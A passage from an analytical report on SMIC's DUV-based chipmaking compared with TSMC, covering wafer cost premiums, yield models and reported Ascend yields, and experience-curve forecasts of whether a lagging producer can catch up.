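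Isolating the effect of DUV would require making the same design on both N+3 and N6. The microscope images offer only hints. SMIC's lowest wires are very narrow and taper towards the bottom, which raises their resistance. The team found only one type of logic cell, with two fins (the raised strips of silicon that carry current) for each kind of transistor, whereas TSMC also offers a faster three-fin cell. Two of Huawei's three core types could not hold their rated top speed. However, SMIC's fins are taller and narrower than TSMC's, which should help efficiency. The teardown is therefore good evidence that density alone does not make a chip efficient, but weak evidence of how much efficiency is lost without EUV.

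### Which extra costs practice can reduce

The extra cost of a DUV wafer has several sources, and experience affects them differently.

| Source of extra cost | What practice can do |
|---|---|
| Defects, uneven gaps and misplaced cuts | Reduce them a great deal, as engineers find the causes |
| Rework, when a misaligned exposure has to be stripped and repeated | Reduce it a great deal |
| Idle tools | Reduce the time lost, through better scheduling, maintenance and fuller order books |
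| Added exposures, depositions and etches | Nothing, unless engineers redesign the layer |
| More tools per wafer | Little, beyond running each tool faster |

The figures in the last two rows are not entirely fixed. Chen notes that rearranging the cuts can reduce the number of masks, and SMIC's patent application describes a way to make a layer with two fewer. But these reductions require changes to the process, so a factory does not get them just by running more wafers.

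The size of the fixed part is the important unknown. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) comes closest to isolating it. In its model, with all yield losses set to zero, patterning a wafer costs a similar amount by various DUV and EUV routes. EUV was still the better choice because it lost fewer chips and took less time. If that holds for SMIC, most of its handicap can be reduced with practice. The result is not strong evidence, though, because it covers a single pitch, finer than any in N+3, and EUV machines have become much faster since 2018.

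A second clue is the cost of a patterning loop, which is one round of exposure, etching and related steps. According to SemiAnalysis, Applied Materials, which makes deposition and etching machines, estimated that an extra EUV loop requires about $350 million of equipment for a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month, plus $70 per wafer in running costs. Spread over five years, the equipment costs about $58 per wafer, bringing the total to nearly $130. Applied had reason to estimate high because it was selling a machine that removes such loops. A DUV loop has a cheaper exposure but may need more deposition and etching. If it costs about the same, ten extra loops would add about $1,300 per wafer. That is 14% of the $9,300 that Khan and Mann estimated TSMC charged per wafer at 7 nm, or about 28% of TSMC's cost if half the price was profit.

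Both clues suggest the fixed part raises the cost of a 7 nm-class wafer by tens of per cent at most. Idle tools could raise it by as much. Outsiders disagree on the size of SMIC's advanced lines. In mid-2025 the investment bank TD Cowen put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at around 20,000 wafers a month, according to LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, while SemiAnalysis gave 45,000 as a conservative figure for 7 nm and below. The same equipment bill is more than twice as much per wafer when spread over 20,000 wafers as over 45,000.

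### The reported 50% premium

News reports often say that SMIC's 5 nm wafers cost 50% more than TSMC's. The figure comes from a February 2024 Financial Times article, *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*, in which three people close to Chinese chip companies said that SMIC had to charge 40% to 50% more than TSMC for products from its 5 nm and 7 nm lines. The article also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's.

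The sources were talking about prices, but within weeks Sohail described the premium as a difference in production cost in *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*. In March 2025 Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the South Korean firm Kiwoom Securities, forecast that SMIC's 5 nm price would be 50% above TSMC's "due to the low yield", according to a Korean news article that Nenni reposted in *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*. Wccftech took the Kiwoom figure from a tipster's social media post and applied it to wafers. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated Wccftech's report and called the figure a cost. Park's numbers closely match those in the Financial Times, so they may not be independent. At best, all these reports rest on three anonymous sources and one forecast.

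Neither is a good guide to what a wafer costs SMIC to make. Suppose TSMC charges $100 for something that costs it $50 to make, roughly its usual margin, and SMIC charges $150. If SMIC earned the same margin, its cost would be $75, or 1.5 times TSMC's. At the 19.3% gross margin that SMIC reported for 2023, its cost would be $121, or 2.4 times TSMC's. If SMIC sold at cost, the ratio would be 3, and subsidies could push it higher by letting SMIC sell at a loss. Taipei Times (2022) raised the possibility that Beijing would cover such losses.

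It also matters whether the premium applies to a wafer or to a working chip. Park's explanation only makes sense for chips, because a low yield does not make a wafer more expensive. With a third of TSMC's yield, SMIC would spend $150 to make a chip that costs TSMC $50, even if their wafers cost the same. If TSMC sells that chip for $100, a 50% premium would only cover SMIC's costs, and only if its wafers cost no more than TSMC's. If the premium applies to wafers, the buyer also pays for the bad dies, and each working chip costs at least four times as much as TSMC's.

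The claim is also weak for 5 nm because SMIC had no 5 nm product on the market in February 2024 or in March 2025, and the process that eventually arrived has the density of TSMC's N6. Unnamed engineers quoted by Asia Times in 2024 said that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost "several times" more than those made with EUV, but they gave no calculation. The 50% figure is usable as a rough report of SMIC's 7 nm prices in early 2024, but it is not suitable for forecasting the cost of a 5 nm wafer.

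### What TSMC and Intel achieved without EUV

Companies that have run a mature DUV process provide better evidence of what one can do. Around 2016, when the industry was planning its 7 nm processes, EUV was not ready for volume production, as Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* described. According to an article on Siemens' chip-design blog from the same period, multi-patterning was also cheaper than EUV at the time. TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process in 2018 using only DUV, and sold it profitably to customers around the world. So a factory can make 7 nm chips without EUV at good yields and a competitive cost. Dick James makes the same point in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, a 2023 article for TechInsights, but adds that production takes longer and yields are probably lower.

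According to Taipei Times, Intel stalled on one process for five years because it could not get enough working chips. Intel called this process 10 nm, though it is about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm. Its finest metal pitch was 36 nm, which required quadruple patterning, while TSMC had stayed at 40 nm, where double patterning was enough. Intel was changing other things at the same time, including the metal in some of its wires, so patterning was not the only cause. But N+3's pitch of 32.5 nm is closer to Intel's than to TSMC's. Intel eventually shipped chips made with the process in large volumes, after years of losses that few companies could have absorbed.

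Both companies also had advantages that SMIC lacks. They could buy the newest DUV scanners and get spare parts and help from the suppliers' engineers. TSMC had many large customers to fill its lines. SMIC may therefore learn more slowly than TSMC did with similar equipment.

Neither case is a guide to 5 nm. TSMC adopted EUV for some layers in later versions of its 7 nm process and relied on it at 5 nm, and no foundry is known to have made 5 nm-class chips in volume without it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV* calls DUV multi-patterning "too unwieldy and expensive" at that node. James thinks DUV multi-patterning can reach 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, but with lower yield and higher cost. According to SemiWiki, Chinese researchers have considered using six masks for a single 5 nm layer. Ahmad and Wagner expect that SMIC would need quadruple patterning on at least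 one more metal layer to match TSMC's 5 nm density. Each such layer adds costs that experience cannot remove and more steps that the factory must get right before its yield can rise.

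## Yield: the share of chips that work, and how it rises

Low yield is the disadvantage SMIC can reduce most through practice, and doubling the yield halves the silicon cost of each working chip. How much further SMIC can improve depends on die size, the number of process steps and its current yield, which outsiders can only estimate.

### Where chips are lost

News reports about "yield" rarely specify which losses they count. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive the production line. Wafers can be lost when they break, miss a step or go through the wrong recipe. Die yield is the share of dies on the surviving wafers that pass their electrical tests. Package yield is the share of accelerators that work after a packaging plant joins the dies to the memory.

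Multiplying the line, die and package yields gives the share of dies that end up in a working accelerator. Epoch AI assumes a package yield of 80% for Huawei. With a die yield of 35% and a line yield of, say, 95%, that share would be only 27%.

A failed package is the most expensive loss, because it can waste good dies and scarce memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If the plant attaches each of the ten parts successfully 97.8% of the time, 80% of the packages work. With 20 parts and the same success rate, only 64% would. Huawei faces this risk because it plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028. Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies and more dies per package, since the next SMIC process adds only about 20% to density.

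Some defective dies are still worth selling. An AI die contains many copies of the same core, so the maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower product. Counting these dies as working can raise the reported yield a great deal.

### Defect density and die size

Most yield models start from the defect density, D0, which is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, derives the standard formula from a simple picture. A wafer of area W has D0 × W defects in random places. Each one has a probability A/W of landing on a particular die of area A, so it misses with probability 1 − A/W. The die works only if every defect misses:

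Y = (1 − A/W)^(D0 × W)

When the die is much smaller than the wafer, this is almost equal to the Poisson formula:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Epoch AI applies the formula to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies a D0 of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or 0.26 per cm². The table shows the predicted yield of larger dies at this D0 and at half of it.

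| Die | Yield at D0 = 0.26 | Yield at D0 = 0.13 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 84% | 1.2-fold |
| 400 mm² (each die in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 59% | 1.7-fold |
| 665 mm² (each die in the Ascend 910C) | 18% | 42% | 2.4-fold |
| 800 mm² (near the largest possible) | 12% | 35% | 2.8-fold |

Halving the defect density saves little on the phone chip, because most of its dies already work, but it cuts the silicon cost of a working 800 mm² die by almost two-thirds. The same factory improvement is therefore worth much more to a maker of AI chips than to a maker of phone chips.

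Leachman points out that defect densities add up across layers, so the effect of multi-patterning on yield can be estimated. If multi-patterning adds ten steps that each contribute 0.005 defects per cm², the phone chip loses 7% of its working dies and the 910C's die loses 28%. A factory can make each step cleaner, but a process with more steps needs fewer defects per step to reach the same yield.

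Salvage has an even larger effect. If 80% of the 910C's die consists of identical cores and the maker accepts one faulty core, the share of dies it can sell rises from 18% to 42% at a D0 of 0.26. Two accurate reports of the same factory's yield could therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count salvaged dies.

### When defects cluster

The Poisson formula assumes that defects fall independently. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any and makes the yield of large dies higher than the formula predicts. Leachman considers the formula accurate for dies below about 25 mm², or when the average die has less than one defect. An 800 mm² die is outside that range at a D0 of 0.26 per cm², since it has about two defects on average.

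The negative binomial formula allows for clustering:

Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α)

A lower α means stronger clustering. An α of 1 describes very strong clustering, and above about 10 the result is almost the same as Poisson. Choosing the right value requires defect data, which foundries seldom publish.

Large dies also do better if some losses don't depend on die size. For example, a faulty recipe may spoil one region of every wafer. Engineers call losses with a recognisable pattern systematic, and Leachman found that systematic losses exceeded random ones in eight of eleven products for which chipmakers supplied data. The simplest correction multiplies the Poisson yield by a fixed factor. The last column below follows one of Leachman's methods and assumes that half of the phone chip's losses are independent of die size. Every column starts from a 70% yield for the phone chip.

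| Die | Poisson | Mild clustering (α = 5) | Strong clustering (α = 1) | Half of losses independent of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 38% | 44% | 48% |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 17% | 29% | 27% |

Epoch AI's 12% yield for an 800 mm² die is therefore near the pessimistic end. Halving the defect density also helps less when defects cluster. With an α of 1, it raises the 800 mm² die's yield 1.6-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

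### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The Ascend 910C combines two dies of about 665 mm², and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, combines two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei must rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

Under the Poisson formula with a D0 of 0.26, a 400 mm² die is twice as likely to work as a 665 mm² die. Each pair of dies also needs 40% less silicon, so one wafer supplies about 3.3 times as many working pairs, before counting the silicon lost at its edge. But each chip has less room for arithmetic. In *The $100 Billion Question*, TechInsights also expects smaller dies with advanced packaging to give Chinese companies reasonable yields.

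The smaller dies also bring SMIC closer to other foundries. Evertiq (2024) gives 90% as the industry norm for a 7 nm yield, and TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) gives 60% as the standard for chips like the 910C. The two benchmarks fit together surprisingly well. A D0 of 0.077 implies 90% for the 137 mm² phone chip and 60% for a 665 mm² die. If SMIC's D0 is 0.26, its yield handicap would raise the silicon cost of a working die by these factors:

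- 1.3 for the phone chip
- 2.1 for a 400 mm² die
- 3.4 for a 665 mm² die

If SMIC halved its D0, the factor for the 400 mm² die would fall to 1.2. These figures cover only the die's cost, which is a small part of an accelerator's price.

Stacking dies can bring back low yields. Huawei plans to bond one logic die on top of another in its AI chips from 2030. If it bonds whole wafers without first picking out the good dies, a stack will work only if both its dies do. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks of phone dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of the stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids most of this loss, but it makes bonding slower and the dies harder to align.

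### How factories raise their yield

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not just from running more wafers. They also found that companies lose some knowledge when they move a process from the place that developed it to a production factory. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development facility, production close by and the same equipment in both places. A new process also slowed improvement on existing ones by drawing engineers away.

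Several of these findings are bad news for SMIC and Huawei. SMIC is working on N+3's successors while still improving N+2 and N+3. Huawei is opening its own dedicated production lines in 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. New factories add capacity, but some will have different machines, and their engineers will need to solve part of the yield problem again. Leachman describes yields collapsing after seemingly harmless changes in water supply, solvents or cleaning, and replacing foreign tools with domestic ones is a much bigger change.

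The best public data on how quickly yields rise are old. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five members of International Sematech, an industry research consortium. They collected monthly yields for processes from 350 nm to 180 nm, adjusted them to a common die size of 50 mm², and measured how quickly the share of lost dies fell.

| Process | Average fall in yield loss per month | Range between products |
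|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 4.4% | 1.5–7.7% |
| 250 nm | 4.0% | 2.0–4.8% |
| 180 nm | 6.5% | 2.1–12.0% |

At the average rates, losses halve in about 10 to 17 months. Different factories had very similar curves at 250 nm, but other figures varied widely, so access to the same generation of equipment does not guarantee the same yield. At 180 nm, one company had a defect density of 1.44 per cm² and another had 0.12, although the two products may have been at different stages.

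Engineers also have to find the cause of a loss before they can fix it. Leachman reports that factories concentrated on causes they had physical evidence for. One participant said, "We work on the problems that we can see." Inspection reveals particles more readily than slight variations within a die, so factories tended to underestimate the variations.

Random variation makes the search harder. Suppose engineers compare 12 wafers made with a new recipe to 12 made with the existing one. Each wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, of which 20% normally work. The difference in yield between the two groups then has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, so the engineers could easily miss a real gain of three points. With phone chips at a 70% yield, each wafer holds about 460 dies and the standard error is 0.9 points. SMIC can therefore learn more from a wafer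 of phone chips, although real wafers vary more than this calculation assumes.

### Why yield learning slows and stops

Yield usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* (Tirkel, 2013) explains this S-shape by giving each process step its own learning curve and multiplying the results. In a simple example, a process has 40 difficult steps, and the loss at each step is halved repeatedly.

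| Loss at each step | Overall yield | Fall in silicon cost per working die |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | – |
| 5% | 13% | 88% |
| 2.5% | 36% | 65% |
| 1.25% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.63% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.31% | 88% | 12% |

At first, fixing one step raises yield only slightly because many others still ruin the die. Leachman adds that large problems hide smaller ones, so engineers find some losses only after removing others. Yield then climbs steeply until few bad dies are left.

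Real yield curves are less smooth. Föll's *Yield Development* notes that companies in Leachman and Berglund's data started production with yields as low as 10% to 20%, and that yields sometimes collapsed for no obvious reason. Few companies exceeded 80%. Even on mature processes, the factories lost at least about 10% of 50 mm² dies. Later processes, at least down to 180 nm, also started and levelled off at lower yields. The 90% norm for 7 nm suggests that this decline did not continue.

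Yield cannot exceed 100%, so raising it gives a one-time saving for each process. Raising yield from 20% can cut the silicon cost of a working die by at most 80%, and raising it from 70% can cut that cost by at most 30%. A forecaster who fits an experience curve to the early years, with costs falling by a fixed percentage for each doubling of output, will therefore overestimate later savings.

When a chipmaker moves to a denser process, its yield drops and has to rise again, though perhaps not from as low a level as before. SMIC's N+3 is a scaled version of its earlier 7 nm processes, so its engineers can reuse some of what they learned on those. Leachman found that companies had fewer systematic losses when they spread major changes over several generations, so SMIC's small steps may be a sensible way to protect its yield.

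### Reported yields at SMIC and Huawei

Most public yield figures for the Ascend chips come from two news stories. The first is a Reuters story from November 2024, which Taipei Times (2024) carried. The second is a Financial Times story from February 2025, which TrendForce summarised, as did Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. LaPedus obtained the most useful figures for SMIC's processes from two analysts, Krish Sankar of TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang. Asia Times quotes unnamed engineers, and *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, in Tom's Hardware, relays an earlier Financial Times story.

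The weakest claims are about 5 nm. They include a forecast from a Korean news article, reposted on SemiWiki as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, and a rumour that Wccftech advises readers to distrust. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* covers Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC.

| Date | Chip or process | Yield | Source | Reliability |
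|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | SMIC 7 nm | Under 40% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Fair: supply-chain checks, given in 2025 |
| Early 2024 | Ascend | 20% | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Weak: given a year later, chip unclear |
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | Under a third of TSMC's | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Weak: unnamed sources |
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | 50% | Asia Times | Weak: unnamed engineers |
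| February 2024 | SMIC 5 nm | 30–40% | Asia Times | Very weak: no product yet |
| 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | Under 50% | Evertiq | Weak: second-hand |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Reuters, in Taipei Times | Fair: unnamed sources |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Reuters, in Taipei Times | Fair: one source briefed on results |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Financial Times, in Tsai and Li | Fair: unnamed industry sources |
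| Mid-2025 | SMIC 7 nm | 60–70% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Fair: supply-chain checks |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC 7 nm, three Huawei chips | 25–46% | Wang, in LaPedus | Fair: a model, not a measurement |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC 5 nm, the same chips | 15–36% | Wang, in LaPedus | Weak: a model of an unfinished process |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC "5.5 nm" pilot line | Under 20% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Fair: one analyst |
| Before launch | SMIC 5 nm | About 30% | SemiWiki | Very weak: a forecast |
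| 2025 | SMIC 5 nm | About 70% | Wccftech | Very weak: a disputed rumour |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon dies made by SMIC | About 20% | Tom's Hardware | Fair: counts dies that miss speed targets as failures |

A 20% yield for large AI dies is compatible with a 70% yield for phone chips. TD Cowen gave its 60–70% figure while discussing smartphone shipments. If that figure applies to a phone chip of about 137 mm², the Poisson formula gives a yield of 8% to 18% for the 910C's die, and the other models give higher yields.

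The two Reuters figures are harder to reconcile because, according to SemiAnalysis, the 910B and 910C can use the same die. The 910C figure may count complete packages, which would explain the difference. If half of the dies work, a quarter of random pairs work, and an 80% package yield reduces that to 20%. But a manufacturer would normally test dies before pairing them, so the match may be a coincidence.

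The reports also differ on timing. Reuters reported a 20% yield for the 910C in November 2024, while the Financial Times dated the 20% yield to early 2024 and the increase to nearly 40% to February 2025. If the Reuters 20% and the Financial Times 40% both refer to the 910C, its yield nearly doubled in about three months. That would be very fast, although a design change or a different way of counting could explain it.

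All of the Ascend figures are less certain because Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC, more than 2.9 million by SemiAnalysis's estimate. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies inside a 910C. A yield for the whole Ascend line may therefore partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing, although Tsai and Li attribute the 40% yield to chips from SMIC's N+2 process.

The stories also differ on what yield is good enough. Reuters put the minimum for commercial viability at more than 70%, while the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line became profitable at nearly 40%. Zuhair's headline, *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal to NVIDIA H100*, does not fit Huawei's reported aim of reaching an industry standard of 60%.

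The yield a chip needs to be profitable depends on its selling price, so no single threshold applies to every chip. Suppose SMIC charges $14,000 for a wafer, which is 50% more than Khan and Mann's 2020 estimate for TSMC. The two dies in a 910C would then cost about $1,750 at a 20% yield and $500 at 70%. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950. At a similar price, the 910C's dies would cost less than a tenth of the revenue even at a 20% yield, so a poor yield limits how many accelerators Huawei can make more than it limits Huawei's ability to sell them at a profit.

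Reports of the yield of SMIC's 7 nm process in early 2024 conflict. One put it at less than a third of TSMC's, which would be below 30% if TSMC's was about 90%, but engineers quoted in Asia Times gave 50%. TD Cowen later put the yield at launch under 40%, which makes the 50% figure look optimistic.

Wang's model also differs from TD Cowen's estimate. It gives a yield of 46% for what is presumably the phone chip, well below 60–70%, but 25% for the large accelerator. If the chips are the size of the Kirin 9020 and the 910C's die, the Poisson formula would predict a yield of about 2% for the larger chip, given 46% for the smaller one. Wang must be assuming that defects cluster strongly or that large losses occur regardless of die size.

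Based on TD Cowen's two figures for 7 nm, SMIC's yield loss fell from more than 60% to about 35% in some 20 months, a rough rate of at least 2.7% a month. Adjusting for die size as Leachman does barely changes this rate. SMIC apparently improved more slowly than the average factory in the Sematech survey but within the survey's range, which fits SMIC's restricted access to equipment.

The public evidence for 2026 is indirect. Ahmad and Wagner conclude from their teardown that N+3 is a less mature process than TSMC's N6. The Financial Times reported in June that it was still uncertain whether Huawei's stacked phone chips could reach commercial yields. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950 uses N+3. If so, Huawei is making data-centre chips on a process that TechInsights judged unsuitable for them, though the dies are much smaller than the 910C's.

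Production volumes do not settle the question either. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 units of one version of the 950 in 2026. Each unit has two dies, so at a package yield of 80% the plan would require about 3,100 wafers a month if the die yield is 35%, or 7,300 if it is 15%. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If the forecast is right, Huawei could meet its target at either yield.

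## Experience curves, and when a lagging producer catches up

Better yield is only one of the ways practice lowers costs. Economists summarise their combined effect in an experience curve, which relates the cost of a unit to the number of units made so far. A forecaster who has a curve for each producer can work out whether the lagging producer's cost penalty will shrink.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aircraft became cheaper to build by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubled. Wright's law is:

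C = C1 × X^(−b)

C is the cost of the latest unit, C1 is the cost of the first, X is the number made so far, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, later units cost:

| Units made so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit |
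|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 | $80 |
| 4 | 2 | $64 |
| 8 | 3 | $51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $11 |

The first doubling of cumulative output takes one more unit and lowers the unit cost by $20, while the tenth takes 512 more units and lowers it by less than $3. A factory with constant annual output doubles its cumulative output in its second year, which cuts its unit cost by 20%. In its sixth year, cumulative output rises by only a fifth, and the unit cost falls by about 6%.

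In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost depends on time instead: C = C0 × e^(−mt). Cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much anyone produces. But if cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, cost also falls at a steady rate under Wright's law, b × g. The two laws then fit the data equally well, with m = b × g.

Memory chips are a good example. In the 37-year series used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), their cost fell by about 36% a year while cumulative output grew by about 89%. On a logarithmic scale, those rates are 0.45 and 0.63, and dividing the first by the second gives a b of 0.70. Fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.68. Annual output varies more than that steady trend suggests, but adding up the years smooths out most of the variation.

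If practice causes costs to fall, a state can speed up the fall by subsidising production. If costs fall with time anyway, early production gains it much less. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative output is well established but the causal link is not. Falling costs may also cause some of the growth in output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

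### Learning rates for memory chips

Economists long quoted a learning rate for chips of 28% per doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study, which had taken its data from a bank's newsletter. The Commerce study compared average prices with total output, apparently only American output, and did not control for anything else.

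Irwin and Klenow used much better data, covering quarterly shipments by 32 companies of seven generations of memory chip from 1974 to 1992. Companies do not publish their unit costs, so the economists inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumed sensitivity of demand to price. Their model also allows for companies that charge less early on because producing more now lowers their later costs.

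The average learning rate was 20%. They then repeated the estimates with a time trend, so that cost could also fall independently of output. (The 16K generation has two entries because there was a later 5-volt version.)

| Memory generation | Learning rate | Learning rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
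| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average falls only slightly, to 18%, and Irwin and Klenow conclude that their result holds. But the estimates for the three newest generations change a lot, and in different directions, as one would expect if output and time rose together too closely to separate their effects. Harald Gruber had the same difficulty in 1992. According to Irwin and Klenow, he found no significant learning in this type of memory once he included current output and time.

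*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly company data on memory chips, reports smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. It finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

These rates apply within one chip generation. The 37-year series gives a much higher rate, 38% per doubling, because it spans many generations and so includes the gains from new processes and designs. A forecaster who uses the higher rate and adds an allowance for new nodes counts the same progress twice.

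Costs inferred from prices can be wrong when government policy affects those prices. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to encourage its chipmakers to cut output. In Irwin and Klenow's model, the agreement appears as a rise of about 25% in Japanese producers' costs for two generations of memory, although their factories had not become less efficient. Chinese chip prices also reflect government policy, so a curve fitted to them could be misleading in the same way.

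### Learning from other companies

A company can learn from its rivals' output as well as its own, for example by hiring their engineers. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a chip made by another company added about 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as a chip it made itself. Companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. The rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so a company usually gained more experience in total from other companies' output than from its own.

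Experience with one generation made an economically meaningful difference to the next in only two of seven cases, 4K to 16K and 256K to 1M.

The best evidence on foundries comes from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026). It uses 17,089 survey responses from wafer buyers, covering 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without their own factories. The data include each foundry's country but not its name. In practice, China mostly means SMIC and Taiwan mostly means TSMC.

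| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output on the same node | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output on other nodes | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output on the same node | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

In the last version, a foundry learns about as much from making one wafer itself as from seven made abroad. It learns about 0.18 times as much from a wafer it makes on another node as from one it makes on the same node.

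The main evidence that producers learn across borders is the price at which latecomers enter. Prices at 90 nm fell quickly in Taiwan and Japan, which started first. China entered later at a lower price, which then fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that Chinese foundries began with knowledge gained elsewhere. They cannot rule out that China subsidised early production instead, but latecomers in other countries show the same pattern.

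The estimates are for wafer prices, which reflect only part of the benefit of better yield. Contracts often require the foundry to replace wafers whose yield is below an agreed minimum, but above that minimum the buyer bears the risk and gets the gains.

### How well the curves forecast

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws by applying them to old data on 62 technologies and comparing the predictions with what happened next. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. Evidently, it is difficult to separate the effect of practice from that of time, even with long records.

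Forecasts for electricity from home solar panels, made with data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for errors of this kind and tested it on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. In its simplest form it is:

Expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

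K is the typical size of a year's surprise on a logarithmic scale, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has seen. The first term grows because surprises accumulate, and the second because the forecaster may have misjudged the trend. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because a year's surprise tends to be in the same direction as the previous year's.

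For memory chips, K is 0.38. With 37 years of data and the correction for runs of good and bad years, the central forecast is that the price falls to 11% of its current level in five years, with about a two-in-three chance that it is between 3% and 35%. Memory prices are unusually volatile, but Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are generally harder to predict.

A young process has far less history to forecast from. SMIC has made 7 nm chips in volume only since 2023, which gives at most three yearly changes. With so little data, the expected squared error of a five-year forecast is more than double what it would be with 37 years of data.

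Even when Lafond and colleagues used the actual future output of 51 technologies, Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law. Their error formula also implies that forecasts will be less accurate for a state planning a rapid expansion. If output grows twice as fast over the next five years as it did over the five years of data used for the forecast, the expected squared error is 2.5 times as large as it would be with unchanged growth.

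It is unclear whether the forecasts tend to predict too much progress or too little. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found slightly slower progress than predicted at long horizons. They had also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs did not clearly fall. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. Their results therefore describe technologies that were already known to improve.

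### The condition for catching up

Let F be the frontier producer and L the lagging one. Each producer's cost falls at a rate of b × g a year through practice, where g is the growth rate of its cumulative output. New nodes and designs reduce it by a further m a year. The cost penalty is L's cost divided by F's, so it grows at the difference between the two rates:

Growth of the penalty = (b_F g_F + m_F) − (b_L g_L + m_L)

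The penalty falls only if L's costs fall faster than F's.

The made-up cases below start from a penalty of 3 and assume a learning rate of 20% for both producers. The growth rates are continuous, so 0.70 means that cumulative output roughly doubles each year.

| | Frontier producer | Lagging producer, expanding | Lagging producer, stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of cumulative output, g | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
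| Gain from practice, b × g | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gain from new nodes and designs, m | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total yearly gain | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Growth of the penalty | – | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Penalty after five years | – | 1.9 | 5.9 |

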